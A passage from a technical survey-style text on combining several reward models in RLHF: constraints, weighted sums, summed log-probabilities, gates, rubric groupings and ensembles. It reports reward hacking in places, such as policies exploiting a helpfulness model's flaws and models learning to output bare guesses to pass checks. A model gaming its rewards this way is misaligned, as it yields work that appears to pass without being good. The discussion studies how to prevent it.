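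*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the underlying problem "safety compensation". It replaces the cost with $\max(c, 0)$, so that a very safe response earns no credit. The average rectified cost is zero only if every response is safe, which restores Dai and colleagues' original goal. Near the end of fine-tuning, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, but only a few were unsafe with the rectified cost.

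Dai and colleagues' own results look much better. Starting from Alpaca-7B, three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of responses to their test prompts that humans judged harmful from 53% to 2.5%, and the model also became more helpful. But each round added new preference data, and from the second round researchers also attacked the model to find prompts on which it failed, so the drop reflects the whole procedure, not just the constraint. The limit also includes an adjustable margin, which can push the average cost well below zero and leave less room for failures.

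They also compared the first round with training at seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as the adaptive multiplier. The multiplier's advantage can't come from its target, because a fixed weight equal to the final $\lambda$ has the same target. Either the best weight was between the ones they tried, or adjusting the weight during training helps the optimisation.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use constraints to prevent overoptimisation. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for similarity to the real next line and another for matching its intent. As either reward rose, an average of other automatic quality metrics first improved and then declined. They call the turning point a proxy point, and found that each reward's proxy point depends on the other reward.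 One of their methods minimises the KL divergence while requiring each average reward to reach its proxy point. The target policy is proportional to $\pi_0\exp(\sum_i \mu_i r_i)$, where each reward's weight $\mu_i$ is a learned multiplier. If the averages must equal their proxy points exactly, a multiplier can be negative, which lowers a reward that has gone past its proxy point.

The constrained methods improved the evaluation scores, but a constraint on the average still allows some responses to go far beyond the proxy point while others stay below it. A utility that flattens at the proxy point would apply to each response individually.

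### What weights can already reach

The common objection that weighted sums miss some efficient trade-offs is correct when the options are single responses, but not when a policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A trade-off is efficient if no other policy does better on one criterion without doing worse on another.

Average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities. If one policy has average rewards (5, −3) and another has (−3, 5), a policy that follows each of them half the time has (1, 1). The achievable averages therefore form a convex set, which has no dents. Any efficient point of such a set lies on a straight line, or a plane if there are more than two criteria, that has the whole set on one side. The slope of the line gives weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum.

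The same argument covers the KL penalty. KL is a convex function of the policy, so the KL of a mixture of two policies from the base is at most the weighted average of their separate KLs. Low KL can therefore be treated as another criterion, and dividing all the weights by the weight on KL gives the usual penalized objective. So every efficient combination of average rewards and KL is achieved by a weighted-sum tilt or by a limit of such tilts.

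A neural network can't represent every distribution, and a single network can't always reproduce a mixture of the outputs of two networks with the same design. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that their constrained problem has a convex structure over distributions but not over the network's parameters. Training can therefore miss trade-offs that are possible in theory. This limit comes from the policy and its training, not from the weighted sum.

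The real weakness of the weighted sum is that it judges efficiency by average reward. Suppose the careful warning scored 0.9 on both criteria instead of 1. Ignoring KL, a policy that always gave the warning would average (0.9, 0.9), while a policy that tossed a coin between the dangerous instructions and the refusal would average (1, 1), which is better on both criteria. No weights would therefore favour the warning, which is the correct result if only average reward matters.

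Average win probability reverses the ranking, because the warning beats each reference 71% of the time and the coin toss beats each one 52% of the time. The efficient policies change because the sigmoid turns each reward into a different quantity before averaging. Weighted sums of these new quantities again reach every efficient trade-off. A nonlinear transformation is therefore useful for changing which quantities are traded against each other, but developers don't need one to reach every efficient trade-off.

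### The utility of each outcome and the utility of averages

Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several rewards, has names for the two ways to apply a nonlinear utility $f$. The *scalarised expected return* averages each reward first and then applies $f$. The *expected scalarised return* applies $f$ to the rewards of each outcome and then averages:

$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[r_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[r_n]\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(r_1,\dots,r_n)\big]$$

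If $f$ is a weighted sum, applying it to the average returns gives the same result as averaging its value over episodes. With other functions, the two methods can rank policies in opposite orders. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy earns an average of 1.5 per step on both objectives and another earns 1. The first policy is better by its averages, but its utility is zero in every episode.

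*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates the choice with a patient who weighs a cure against side effects and cares about their own outcome rather than the average over patients. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends applying the utility to each outcome when it represents risk, fairness or saturation, where more of something stops being useful.

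In KL-regularised training, applying a function to the average rewards still gives the target policy of a weighted sum. Suppose developers maximise a smooth function $f$ of the average rewards, minus the KL penalty. Giving a little more probability to a response changes $f$ at the rate $\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$, where $w_i$ is the slope of $f$ with respect to the $i$-th average. The target is therefore the tilt for that weighted sum, with the slopes taken at the optimum. However complex $f$ is, it only sets the weights, as does the constraint in Safe RLHF. Applying $f$ to each response's rewards instead puts $f$ itself in the exponent, and the tilted policy can then favour the careful warning over both extremes.

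Averages are the right quantity for some criteria. A company that pays for every token it generates can set a budget for average length, because short answers offset the cost of long ones. But an average is misleading for safety, because refusing one user does not offset giving another user instructions for making poisonous gas.

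## Requiring every criterion at once: adding log-probabilities

Developers who want every response to be both helpful and harmless can build that requirement into the exponent. Wang and colleagues do this with the same method they used to derive the log-sigmoid for a single reward.

### From a joint requirement to a sum

For each criterion $i$, let $G_i$ be 1 if a judge would prefer the response to a reference response on that criterion, and 0 if not. The references can differ between criteria. Let $G_{\text{AND}}$ be 1 only if every $G_i$ is 1, which makes it the conjunction (logical AND) of the separate judgements. The target policy weights each base response by its chance of being good on everything:

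$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\;p(G_{\text{AND}}=1\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

The tilted policy matches this target at every $\beta$ if the utility is $\log p(G_{\text{AND}}=1\mid x,y)$.

Separate reward models can't supply that number on their own. Each one gives the probability $p_i = \sigma(r_i - r_{\text{ref},i})$ that the response is good on its own criterion, but the probabilities of separate events don't determine the probability that all of them happen. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on each criterion is independent of the others. The joint probability is then the product of the $p_i$, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

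$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_{\text{ref},i}(x)\big)$$

This is their Theorem 2. The assumption applies only to judgements of one fixed response, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still be strongly related across different responses. They were negatively correlated in Wang and colleagues' base policy.

The formula breaks the tie that summing raw rewards left between two responses. The first beats the references with probability 0.9 on both criteria, and the second with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Adding raw rewards multiplies the odds, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the first response and 0.82 × 99 = 81 for the second, so the odds multiplier between them is 1. Adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.81 and 0.4455, so the multiplier at $\beta = 1$ is about 1.8 in favour of the first response.

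In the earlier example about poisonous gas, the detailed instructions, the careful warning and the refusal all had the same total reward. The warning would pass both judgements 53% of the time, and the other two would each do so 4.7% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the new target gives the warning 74% of the probability, up from 20% in the base policy.

### Where the next point of reward counts most

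The slope of $\log\sigma$ is one minus the probability, so an extra point of reward on criterion $i$ raises the utility by about $1 - p_i$. This marginal weight depends on the response and is 50 times as large for a criterion with $p = 0.5$ as for one with $p = 0.99$, so training favors improvement on the criteria a response is failing. For the detailed instructions, the marginal weights are 0.007 on helpfulness and 0.95 on harmlessness. Raising their helpfulness reward from +5 to +13 would multiply their odds by less than 1.01, whereas with an equally weighted sum of raw rewards it would multiply them by about 3,000.

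Most of the 50-to-1 ratio comes from saturation. As reward increases, probability rises about 25 times as fast at 0.5 as at 0.99, and the logarithm doubles that ratio. A plain sum of probabilities would therefore also give little weight to further gains on criteria that a response already meets.

The logarithm matters more when probabilities are low. Suppose one criterion has $p = 0.01$ and another has $p = 0.5$. If we add probabilities, a small increase in reward on the first criterion raises the sum only about a twenty-fifth as much as the same increase on the second, so training would neglect the first. If we add log-probabilities, the increase on the first criterion raises the sum about twice as much as the increase on the second.

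Using the joint probability as the utility, rather than its logarithm, would multiply every criterion's marginal weight by the joint probability and leave the ratios between the weights unchanged. If ten criteria each had $p = 0.1$, that factor would be one in ten billion, and the utility would give almost no guidance. The sum of logarithms gives each of the ten a marginal weight of 0.9.

### References in place of weights

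Wang and colleagues add the log-probabilities without weights, because they see no clear motivation or interpretation for weighting them. Changing the reference rewards has a similar effect. If developers lower the helpfulness reference, responses exceed it more easily, the helpfulness term flattens sooner, and harmlessness gets more influence.

But weights on the log terms can naturally be read as numbers of independent judges. Since $w\log p = \log p^w$, a weight of 2 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness gives the log-probability that two judges approve the response's harmlessness and one approves its helpfulness. Dividing the utility by $\beta$ then multiplies both numbers by $1/\beta$.

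Weights and references act on different responses, as the poisonous-gas example shows. All the policies in the table use $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Base | Equal terms | Harmlessness reference raised by 2 | Harmlessness weight of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Careful warning | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| KL from base | 0 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 |

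Doubling the weight doubles the penalty for every failure, which penalizes the instructions most because they fail badly. Raising the reference changes what counts as harmless, so the warning now passes the harmlessness judgement only 27% of the time, and the refusal gains as a result. Developers who think the standard is right but want to penalize failures more should therefore change the weight, and those who think the standard is too low should change the reference. With raw rewards, a weight of 2 on harmlessness at $\beta = 1$ would give the refusal a probability of 99%.

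As with weighted sums, reward models with different scales can have unequal influence even when their terms are weighted equally. Doubling all of one model's scores roughly doubles the log-sigmoid penalties for clear failures but barely changes the values for clear successes.

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such differences for language models that judge responses against written criteria. The score was the log-odds of the judge answering "yes" rather than "no". With Mistral-7B as the judge, responses that met a criterion scored about 22 points higher on average than those that didn't, with a standard deviation of about 9 points in this gap across criteria. In a sum of log-sigmoids, a confidently detected failure could therefore lower the total several times as much as an equally serious one detected hesitantly.

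Rescaling didn't help when Fan and colleagues tested it. They used the true labels to give every criterion the same gap, and the share of candidate groups that the summed scores ranked entirely correctly fell from 75% to 70%. This is partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies that criterion's noise. They counted a ranking as correct if responses meeting more criteria came higher, so the experiment doesn't directly test conjunction.

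### Helpful and harmless at the same time

Wang and colleagues tested the sum with the reward models and base policy from their single-reward experiments. They used it for PPO and for best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to 191.

The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw rewards, $w\,r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{harm}}$. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best, which was $w = 0.5$ for best-of-k and $w = 0.6$ for PPO. They chose the references to match these weights. For best-of-k, both were the base policy's median reward on the prompt. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. These references are lower than the 85th percentile they used for helpfulness alone, because meeting both goals is harder and the utility is less likely to saturate early.

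A response succeeded if the T5-XXL evaluator scored it above the median for base responses on both criteria. If the two scores were unrelated across base responses, a quarter of those responses would succeed. The transformed sum had a higher success rate than the baseline with both methods. Under PPO, it led at every KL distance, and its lead was largest far from the base policy, where the baseline's success rate fell.

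The best-of-k result is better evidence about the combination rule. Best-of-k involves no training, so the gain can't come from smoother optimisation. Since transforming a single reward never changes what best-of-k returns, the whole gain must come from how the two rewards combine. Even best-of-191 is only about 4.3 nats from the base policy, while some of the PPO policies were about 14 nats away, so best-of-k leaves less room for reward hacking.

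The gain still mixes two effects of the transformed sum, which favours balanced responses and also limits the damage from a single overrated score. If the helpfulness model wrongly gave one response a reward of +20, a raw sum would almost certainly select it, however harmful it was. The experiment can't show how much each effect contributed.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the balance by plotting the two rewards against each other. For best-of-191 and for PPO policies about 14 nats from the base, a response's two rewards were often similar with the transformed sum, while one was often much higher than the other with the raw sum. They also found that training on the raw sum made reward hacking worse than training on one reward did. The policy learned to produce responses with very high harmlessness scores, then exploited the helpfulness model's flaws even more to keep the helpfulness score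 up.

The success measure closely matches the method's goal. Both require every criterion to be met at once, and in the best-of-k experiment the measure's thresholds are the same percentiles as the method's reference values. The baseline could beat the method on a measure that let a large gain on one criterion offset a small loss on the other. These results therefore show that the method achieves its goal, but developers have to decide separately whether they want to require every criterion at once. As in the single-reward experiments, the evaluator may also make the same mistakes as the reward models.

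The PPO runs used prompts from the helpfulness data only, because earlier work on these datasets had found that the two goals conflicted and had needed a larger share of helpfulness prompts. The prompts therefore probably included few requests that invited serious harm. The tilts were also strong. For the transformed sum, $1/\beta$ ranged from about 9 to 70, and the strongest setting corresponds to unanimous approval by 70 helpfulness judges and 70 harmlessness judges.

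### Pass/fail checks

The argument about marginal weights needs scores that vary smoothly. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried the transformed sum with checks that return only 0 or 1. They trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with GRPO and no KL penalty. One check tested whether the final answer was correct, and the other tested whether the response was shorter than 200 tokens.

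They replaced each result $R$ with $\log\sigma(4(R - \tfrac12))$, which is −0.13 for a pass and −2.13 for a fail. A pass is worth 2 points more than a fail, regardless of the other check, so the transformed sum is a rescaled count of the passes. GRPO's standardisation cancels the scale, so the method gives the same updates as adding the raw results. In Li and colleagues' runs, the two performed the same within noise.

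Both did badly, and the models learned to reply with only a guess, about nine tokens long. The smaller model solved 14% of held-out problems within four attempts after training with the plain sum, compared with 48% after training on correctness alone. The larger model solved 22% and 63%, respectively.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the experiment used the wrong probabilities in the formula. If a checker is always right, a failed response has $p = 0$ and a log-probability of minus infinity, but the constants in the experiment correspond to a 12% chance that the response is good. For reliable checks, a conjunction can instead use the product of the results, which is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise.

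Li and colleagues tested this rule too, and it also led to bare guesses. A long correct solution received no reward, the same as a wrong answer, so training did not reward the model for learning to solve problems before it could solve them briefly. The share of responses that were both correct and short was 12.5% for the smaller model and about 21% for the larger, compared with 4% and 12% under correctness-only training. But a different rule, which gave full credit for short correct answers, half credit for long correct ones and none for wrong ones, reached 16% and 33% and also preserved most of the models' ability to solve problems.

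All-or-nothing rewards did better than a weighted sum in medicine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with rubrics, which are checklists of written criteria that a language model judge marks one by one. The usual reward is a weighted sum of the marks. The alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria. It also rewrites each group as one description and adds a clause naming a failure that forfeits the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

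The table gives two scores from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Coverage is measured with detailed checklists like those used in training, and appropriateness with doctor-written criteria not used in training.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
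| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. With a weighted sum, a policy could miss the key decision and make up the lost points by giving unrequested advice. Strict conjunction may not explain the improvement, because a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group did about as well, as did a single overall score for the whole checklist. All these policies still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

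The single-group version requires every criterion at once. In about two thirds of the sets of responses that GRPO compared, every response got the same reward, so those sets gave no training signal. With pass/fail criteria, improving on one criterion raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that all the others in the group hold. If a policy meets each of five criteria 20% of the time, independently, the chance that the other four hold is 1 in 625. Using graded scores and summing their logarithms avoids this problem, because progress on one criterion raises the reward regardless of the others.

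A compromise is to require only the most important criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum but sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion fails or if two or more are only partly met.

### How much depends on independence

Without the independence assumption, the separate probabilities still put limits on the joint one:

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\; p(G_{\text{AND}}=1\mid x,y)\;\le\;\min_i p_i$$

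The joint probability is lowest when failures overlap as little as possible and highest when they overlap as much as possible.

Dependence between the two judgements hardly matters for the pair of responses discussed above. Whatever the dependence, the response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.9 passes both judgements between 80% and 90% of the time, and the response with 0.45 and 0.99 passes both between 44% and 45% of the time. The odds multiplier at $\beta = 1$ is therefore between 1.78 and 2.05.

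With a long list of criteria, however, assuming independence can be badly wrong. If the judgements are independent, a response with a probability of 0.9 on each of ten criteria passes them all 35% of the time, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 90%. A second response, with 0.99 on nine criteria and 0.4 on the tenth, would pass them all 37% of the time under independence, so the sum of logarithms slightly favours it. But if the first response's failures all coincide, the first is more than twice as likely as the second to pass every criterion.

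Whether independence is a reasonable assumption depends on who judges the response. The response is held fixed, so only the judgements can vary. If a different randomly chosen person judges each criterion, the verdicts are independent. But a real user judges the same response on every criterion. A strict user might reject it on several and a lenient one on none, so the verdicts tend to agree. The product then underestimates the chance of satisfying one user on every criterion.

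Overlapping criteria cause a similar error. If three checklist items state the same requirement in different words, a judge will give the same verdict on all three, and the sum will count that verdict three times, as if the criterion had a weight of 3. Developers could check for such errors by asking annotators whether a response is good on all criteria at once and comparing the answers with the product of the separate probabilities.

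A long list also makes the sum more vulnerable to a single mistake, since the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. If a reward model wrongly gives a good response a probability of 0.001 on one criterion, the penalty is about 6.9, the same as for ten criteria at 0.5 each.

### Graphs of dependent criteria

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, model a different kind of dependence, in which one criterion should count only if another holds. For example, a response shouldn't get full marks for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong. Before training, their method, GEAR, uses a language model to draw a graph for each rubric, with arrows from parent criteria to the criteria that depend on them. The model draws the graph from the prompt and the rubric, without any responses.

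Each arrow has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the dependent criterion's probability that remains if the parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. It is 0 for an activation arrow, which marks a criterion that applies only in certain circumstances. For instance, a penalty for leaving out medical caveats applies only if the response gives clinical advice. GEAR works through the graph from parents to children and adjusts the judge's score $p_i$ for each criterion:

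$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j\in\text{parents}(i)}\big(q_j + (1-q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big), \qquad u = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The reward is therefore a weighted sum of adjusted probabilities, with no logarithm. It doesn't estimate the chance that every criterion holds, and the penalty is finite even when a criterion is certain to fail.

The difference is clear with two equally weighted criteria, where accurate facts are a strong prerequisite for good use of evidence.

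| Facts | Use of evidence | Plain average | GEAR | Sum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −2.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −1.39 |

GEAR ranks the response with accurate facts and little evidence first, while a conjunction ranks the balanced one first and the other two equally. The conjunction would give the same ranking if it were computed from GEAR's graph. If all the criteria describe desirable features, the probability that they all hold under the graphical model is still the product of the judge's original scores, because the discounts apply only when a parent fails. The logarithm of that product is the same sum as in Theorem 2.

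Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on medical, writing and legal tasks. Qwen3-8B judged responses against the criteria during training, and Qwen3-32B scored the final policies. The table gives average scores over the three benchmarks and three training runs. Hard gating uses the same graph but removes all credit for a criterion when its parent fails.

| Combination rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
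|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into each criterion, then a weighted sum | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The graph's structure contributed to the gain. On the medical benchmark with Qwen, a graph with randomly rewired arrows scored 55.8, slightly below the weighted sum's 56.7, while the correct graph with a single retention factor scored 60.4 and full GEAR scored 62.9. But just writing the conditions into the criteria produced more than half of the average gain. GEAR still led the weighted sum by 5.4 to 6.3 points with other evaluators, including GPT-4.1 on the medical benchmark. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, human annotators preferred GEAR's response in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties.

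The experiments don't include a sum of log-probabilities, so they can't show whether GEAR would beat one. But hard gating's poor result shows that strict requirements are risky when the judge is unreliable. In 300 cases that people labelled, hard gating kept only 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while GEAR kept 65%. GEAR also cut undeserved credit from 0.082 to 0.010 on a normalised scale. A rubric in the medical benchmark has about eleven arrows, and under hard gating one wrong verdict on a parent can remove the credit for every criterion that depends on it.

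## Any criterion, the weakest criterion or the average: other rules of combination

Adding log-probabilities conditions the base policy on a response being good on every criterion. Developers can condition on other events in the same way, and the event they choose fixes the rule for combining rewards. As before, $p_i$ is the probability that a response beats the reference on criterion $i$, and the judgements are independent. Being good on at least one criterion gives the first utility below, and being good on a criterion drawn at random gives the second:

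$$u_{\text{any}} = \log\Big(1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Big), \qquad u_{\text{random}} = \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)$$

A third option is the log of the lowest probability, $u_{\min} = \log\min_i p_i$. This is the log-probability of meeting every criterion when failures overlap as much as possible.

The table compares the rules at $\beta = 1$, first on the pair of responses with probabilities 0.9/0.9 and 0.45/0.99, then on the question about poisonous gas.

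| Event in the utility | Odds multiplier, 0.9/0.9 against 0.45/0.99 | Detailed instructions | Careful warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| At least one criterion | 0.995 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| A random criterion | 1.25 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Every criterion | 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| The weakest criterion | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.08 |

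The "at least one" rule barely changes the policy because all three responses are nearly certain to meet at least one criterion. It suits criteria that are real alternatives, such as solving a problem or admitting that the model can't. But it also gives reward models many chances to pass a bad response by mistake. A response that fails ten criteria, but has a 5% chance of being passed on each by mistake, passes at least one about 40% of the time.

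The minimum differs from the sum of logs mainly on long lists of criteria, because under the minimum, small chances of failure on many criteria don't add up, and repeating a criterion in different words doesn't change the score. But improving any criterion except the weakest doesn't raise the score either, so 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.99 score the same.

### Mixtures and products

Let $\pi_i$ be the base policy conditioned on being good on criterion $i$ alone, and let $Z_i$ be the share of base responses that are good on it. Then $\pi_0\,p_i = Z_i\,\pi_i$, and at $\beta = 1$ the targets for two criteria are

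$$\pi_{\text{random}} = \frac{Z_1\pi_1 + Z_2\pi_2}{Z_1+Z_2}, \qquad \pi_{\text{every}} \propto \frac{\pi_1\,\pi_2}{\pi_0}$$

The random-criterion target is a mixture of the conditioned policies, so one can sample from it by picking one of them at random and drawing a response. In the poisonous-gas example, the mixture uses the helpful policy 58% of the time and the harmless one 42%, because more base responses are helpful than harmless. A specialist, a response that is excellent on one criterion and terrible on another, stays common because one of the two policies makes it more likely. Conjunction gives a product, which is large only for responses that have a reasonable probability relative to the base under both conditioned policies.

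This contrast weakens as the tilt gets stronger. At $\beta = 1/7$, the random-criterion rule requires approval from seven judges, each checking a criterion drawn at random. All seven check the same criterion less than 2% of the time, so a specialist rarely passes, and the target in the example is almost identical to the conjunction's at $\beta = 1$. The two rules can still rank responses differently. For any $\beta$, the average ranks 0.99/0.45 above 0.7/0.7, while the product ranks it below.

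### Combining image models

Du, Li and Mordatch (2020) had already used sums and products of distributions this way for image generation. In *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, they trained separate models for concepts such as an object's colour or position. An energy-based model gives each image an energy $E$ and a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$, so the negative energy acts as a utility. For AND, they multiplied the distributions, which adds the energies. For OR, they added the distributions, which gives a log-sum-exp of the negative energies. The random-criterion utility is also a log-sum-exp, in its case of log-probabilities.

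They checked the results with a classifier on simple rendered scenes. The colour model alone got the colour right in 99.7% of images and the position right in 13%. The position model alone got the colour right in 20% and the position right in 98%. The product of the two models got the colour right in 81% and the position right in 80%. For OR, they combined models for two opposite corners of the scene, and the object appeared in one corner in 43% of images and in the other in 41%.

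A sum of distributions isn't quite a logical OR, because it counts twice any image that satisfies both concepts. The corner test couldn't detect the difference, since one object can't be in two corners. The product of distributions also leaves out the division by the base distribution. The omission is harmless if every image is equally likely beforehand, but with language models it would count the base policy twice. In the poisonous-gas example, multiplying the two conditioned policies without dividing gives the warning a probability of 57%, compared with 74% for the exact conjunction.

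Garipov, De Peuter and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Sculpting of Iterative Generative Processes*, derive a different AND that needs no base distribution. They start from an equal mixture of two models, $p_1$ and $p_2$. Imagine two observers who see a sample and independently guess which model produced it, each naming a model with the probability that Bayes' rule gives. Conditioning on the first observer naming model 1 and the second naming model 2 leaves samples that could plausibly have come from either:

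$$p(x) \propto \frac{p_1(x)\,p_2(x)}{p_1(x)+p_2(x)}$$

They call this the harmonic mean. For the two conditioned policies in the example, it gives the warning a probability of 66%. If both observers name model 1, the result is a "contrast", which favours samples typical of model 1 and not of model 2. The contrast is always a valid distribution, but dividing one distribution by a power of another does not always give one.

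Sampling from these combinations takes extra work. Diffusion models build an image in many small steps, and adding two models' outputs at each step doesn't produce the product of their final distributions. Combining language models token by token has the same problem. For diffusion models, Garipov and colleagues train a classifier to steer the steps, while *The Superposition of Diffusion Models Using the Itô Density Estimator* (2024) reweights the models automatically during generation to imitate AND and OR.

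### Letting one score take over

A gate uses one score to decide whether another counts. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes a well-known example from the training of its chat models, which used a safety score $R_s$ and a helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_s < 0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

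On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that the 0.15 threshold flagged were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. Tagging prompts that might elicit unsafe responses provided a second safeguard.

The developers then applied the logit, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, and whitened the result, which usually means shifting and rescaling it to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logit undoes the sigmoid that had mapped the scores to the 0–1 range, so the utility is back on the log-odds scale of a raw reward and doesn't flatten for good responses as the log-sigmoid does. The rescaling acts like a change in $\beta$.

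In the poisonous-gas example, the tag changes which response the policy favors if the rewards are used as the log-odds scores, without the whitening. If the prompt has a tag, only harmlessness counts, and at $\beta = 1$ the refusal gets 99% of the probability. If it has none, the instructions fall below the threshold and keep their safety score of −3, while the warning and the refusal get their helpfulness scores of +1 and −3, so the warning gets 93%.

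The rule also compares scores from different models directly. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.10 gets a log-odds score of −2.2. A safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9, so the unsafe response ranks higher.

A later rule from OpenAI avoids this reversal by multiplying the scores. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward for safety-related prompts in GPT-5's training as $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has $s = 0$, so it gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal also scores poorly, because $h$ includes "indirect" helpfulness, such as explaining the refusal and offering safe alternatives.

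If $h$ and $s$ were independent probabilities of being good, their product would be the probability that a response is good on both criteria. Conjunction takes the logarithm of this probability, but the product rule does not, so its penalty for failure is limited. At $\beta = 1$, a perfect response gains a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$ over a severe violation, so a firm ban needs a small $\beta$.

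Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training the model to comply or refuse, using two otherwise matched models and about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new approach was safer on dual-use prompts, where a request could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. It also used different supervised examples before reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying.

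Gates can also stop a policy from collecting easy rewards while failing at the main task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training an agent, reports that reward hacking stopped once rewards for good working habits were scaled by the correctness of the answer. This worked because partly correct answers earned partial credit. If nearly every attempt scores zero for correctness, good habits earn almost no reward. In that case, the account suggests starting with supervised training, partial credit or easier tasks.

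### Several models of the same criterion

Combining five reward models that each score a different criterion is a different problem from combining five models of helpfulness. When all five score helpfulness, their disagreement reflects uncertainty about a single number, and adding their log-probabilities would count helpfulness five times.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single "effective" reward should replace an uncertain one. The tilt weights a response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a natural step is to average this weight over the possible values of $r$. Converting the average back into a reward gives

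$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

This is never below the mean reward, because the exponential gives high values extra weight. With an ensemble, the policy is a mixture of the policies that the separate models would produce, so it keeps the responses that any one model scores highly, including those scored highly by mistake.

The pessimistic version imagines an adversary who can change the beliefs about $r$ but pays a KL penalty for doing so. The adversary shifts belief towards low rewards, in proportion to $e^{-r/\beta}$, and the effective reward becomes

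$$\tilde r_{\text{pess}} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the two formulas simplify to $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ and $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a standard deviation of one point adds or subtracts five points. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's coefficient equal to the policy's only for simplicity, and the two can differ. The pessimistic reward approaches the mean as the adversary's coefficient grows, and the lowest value in the ensemble as the coefficient shrinks.

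*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had proposed three rules for ensembles: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The Gaussian formula is the third rule with a multiple of $1/2\beta$.

In the original four-response example, suppose ten reward models all give C a reward of 2. Eight of them give D a reward of 6, while the other two give it −2, the same as A.

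| Rule, with β = 1 | Effective reward of D | Odds multiplier, D against C |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 5.8 | 44 |
| Mean | 4.4 | 11 |
| Pessimistic | −0.4 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian approximation to pessimistic | −1.3 | 0.04 |
| Minimum | −2 | 0.02 |

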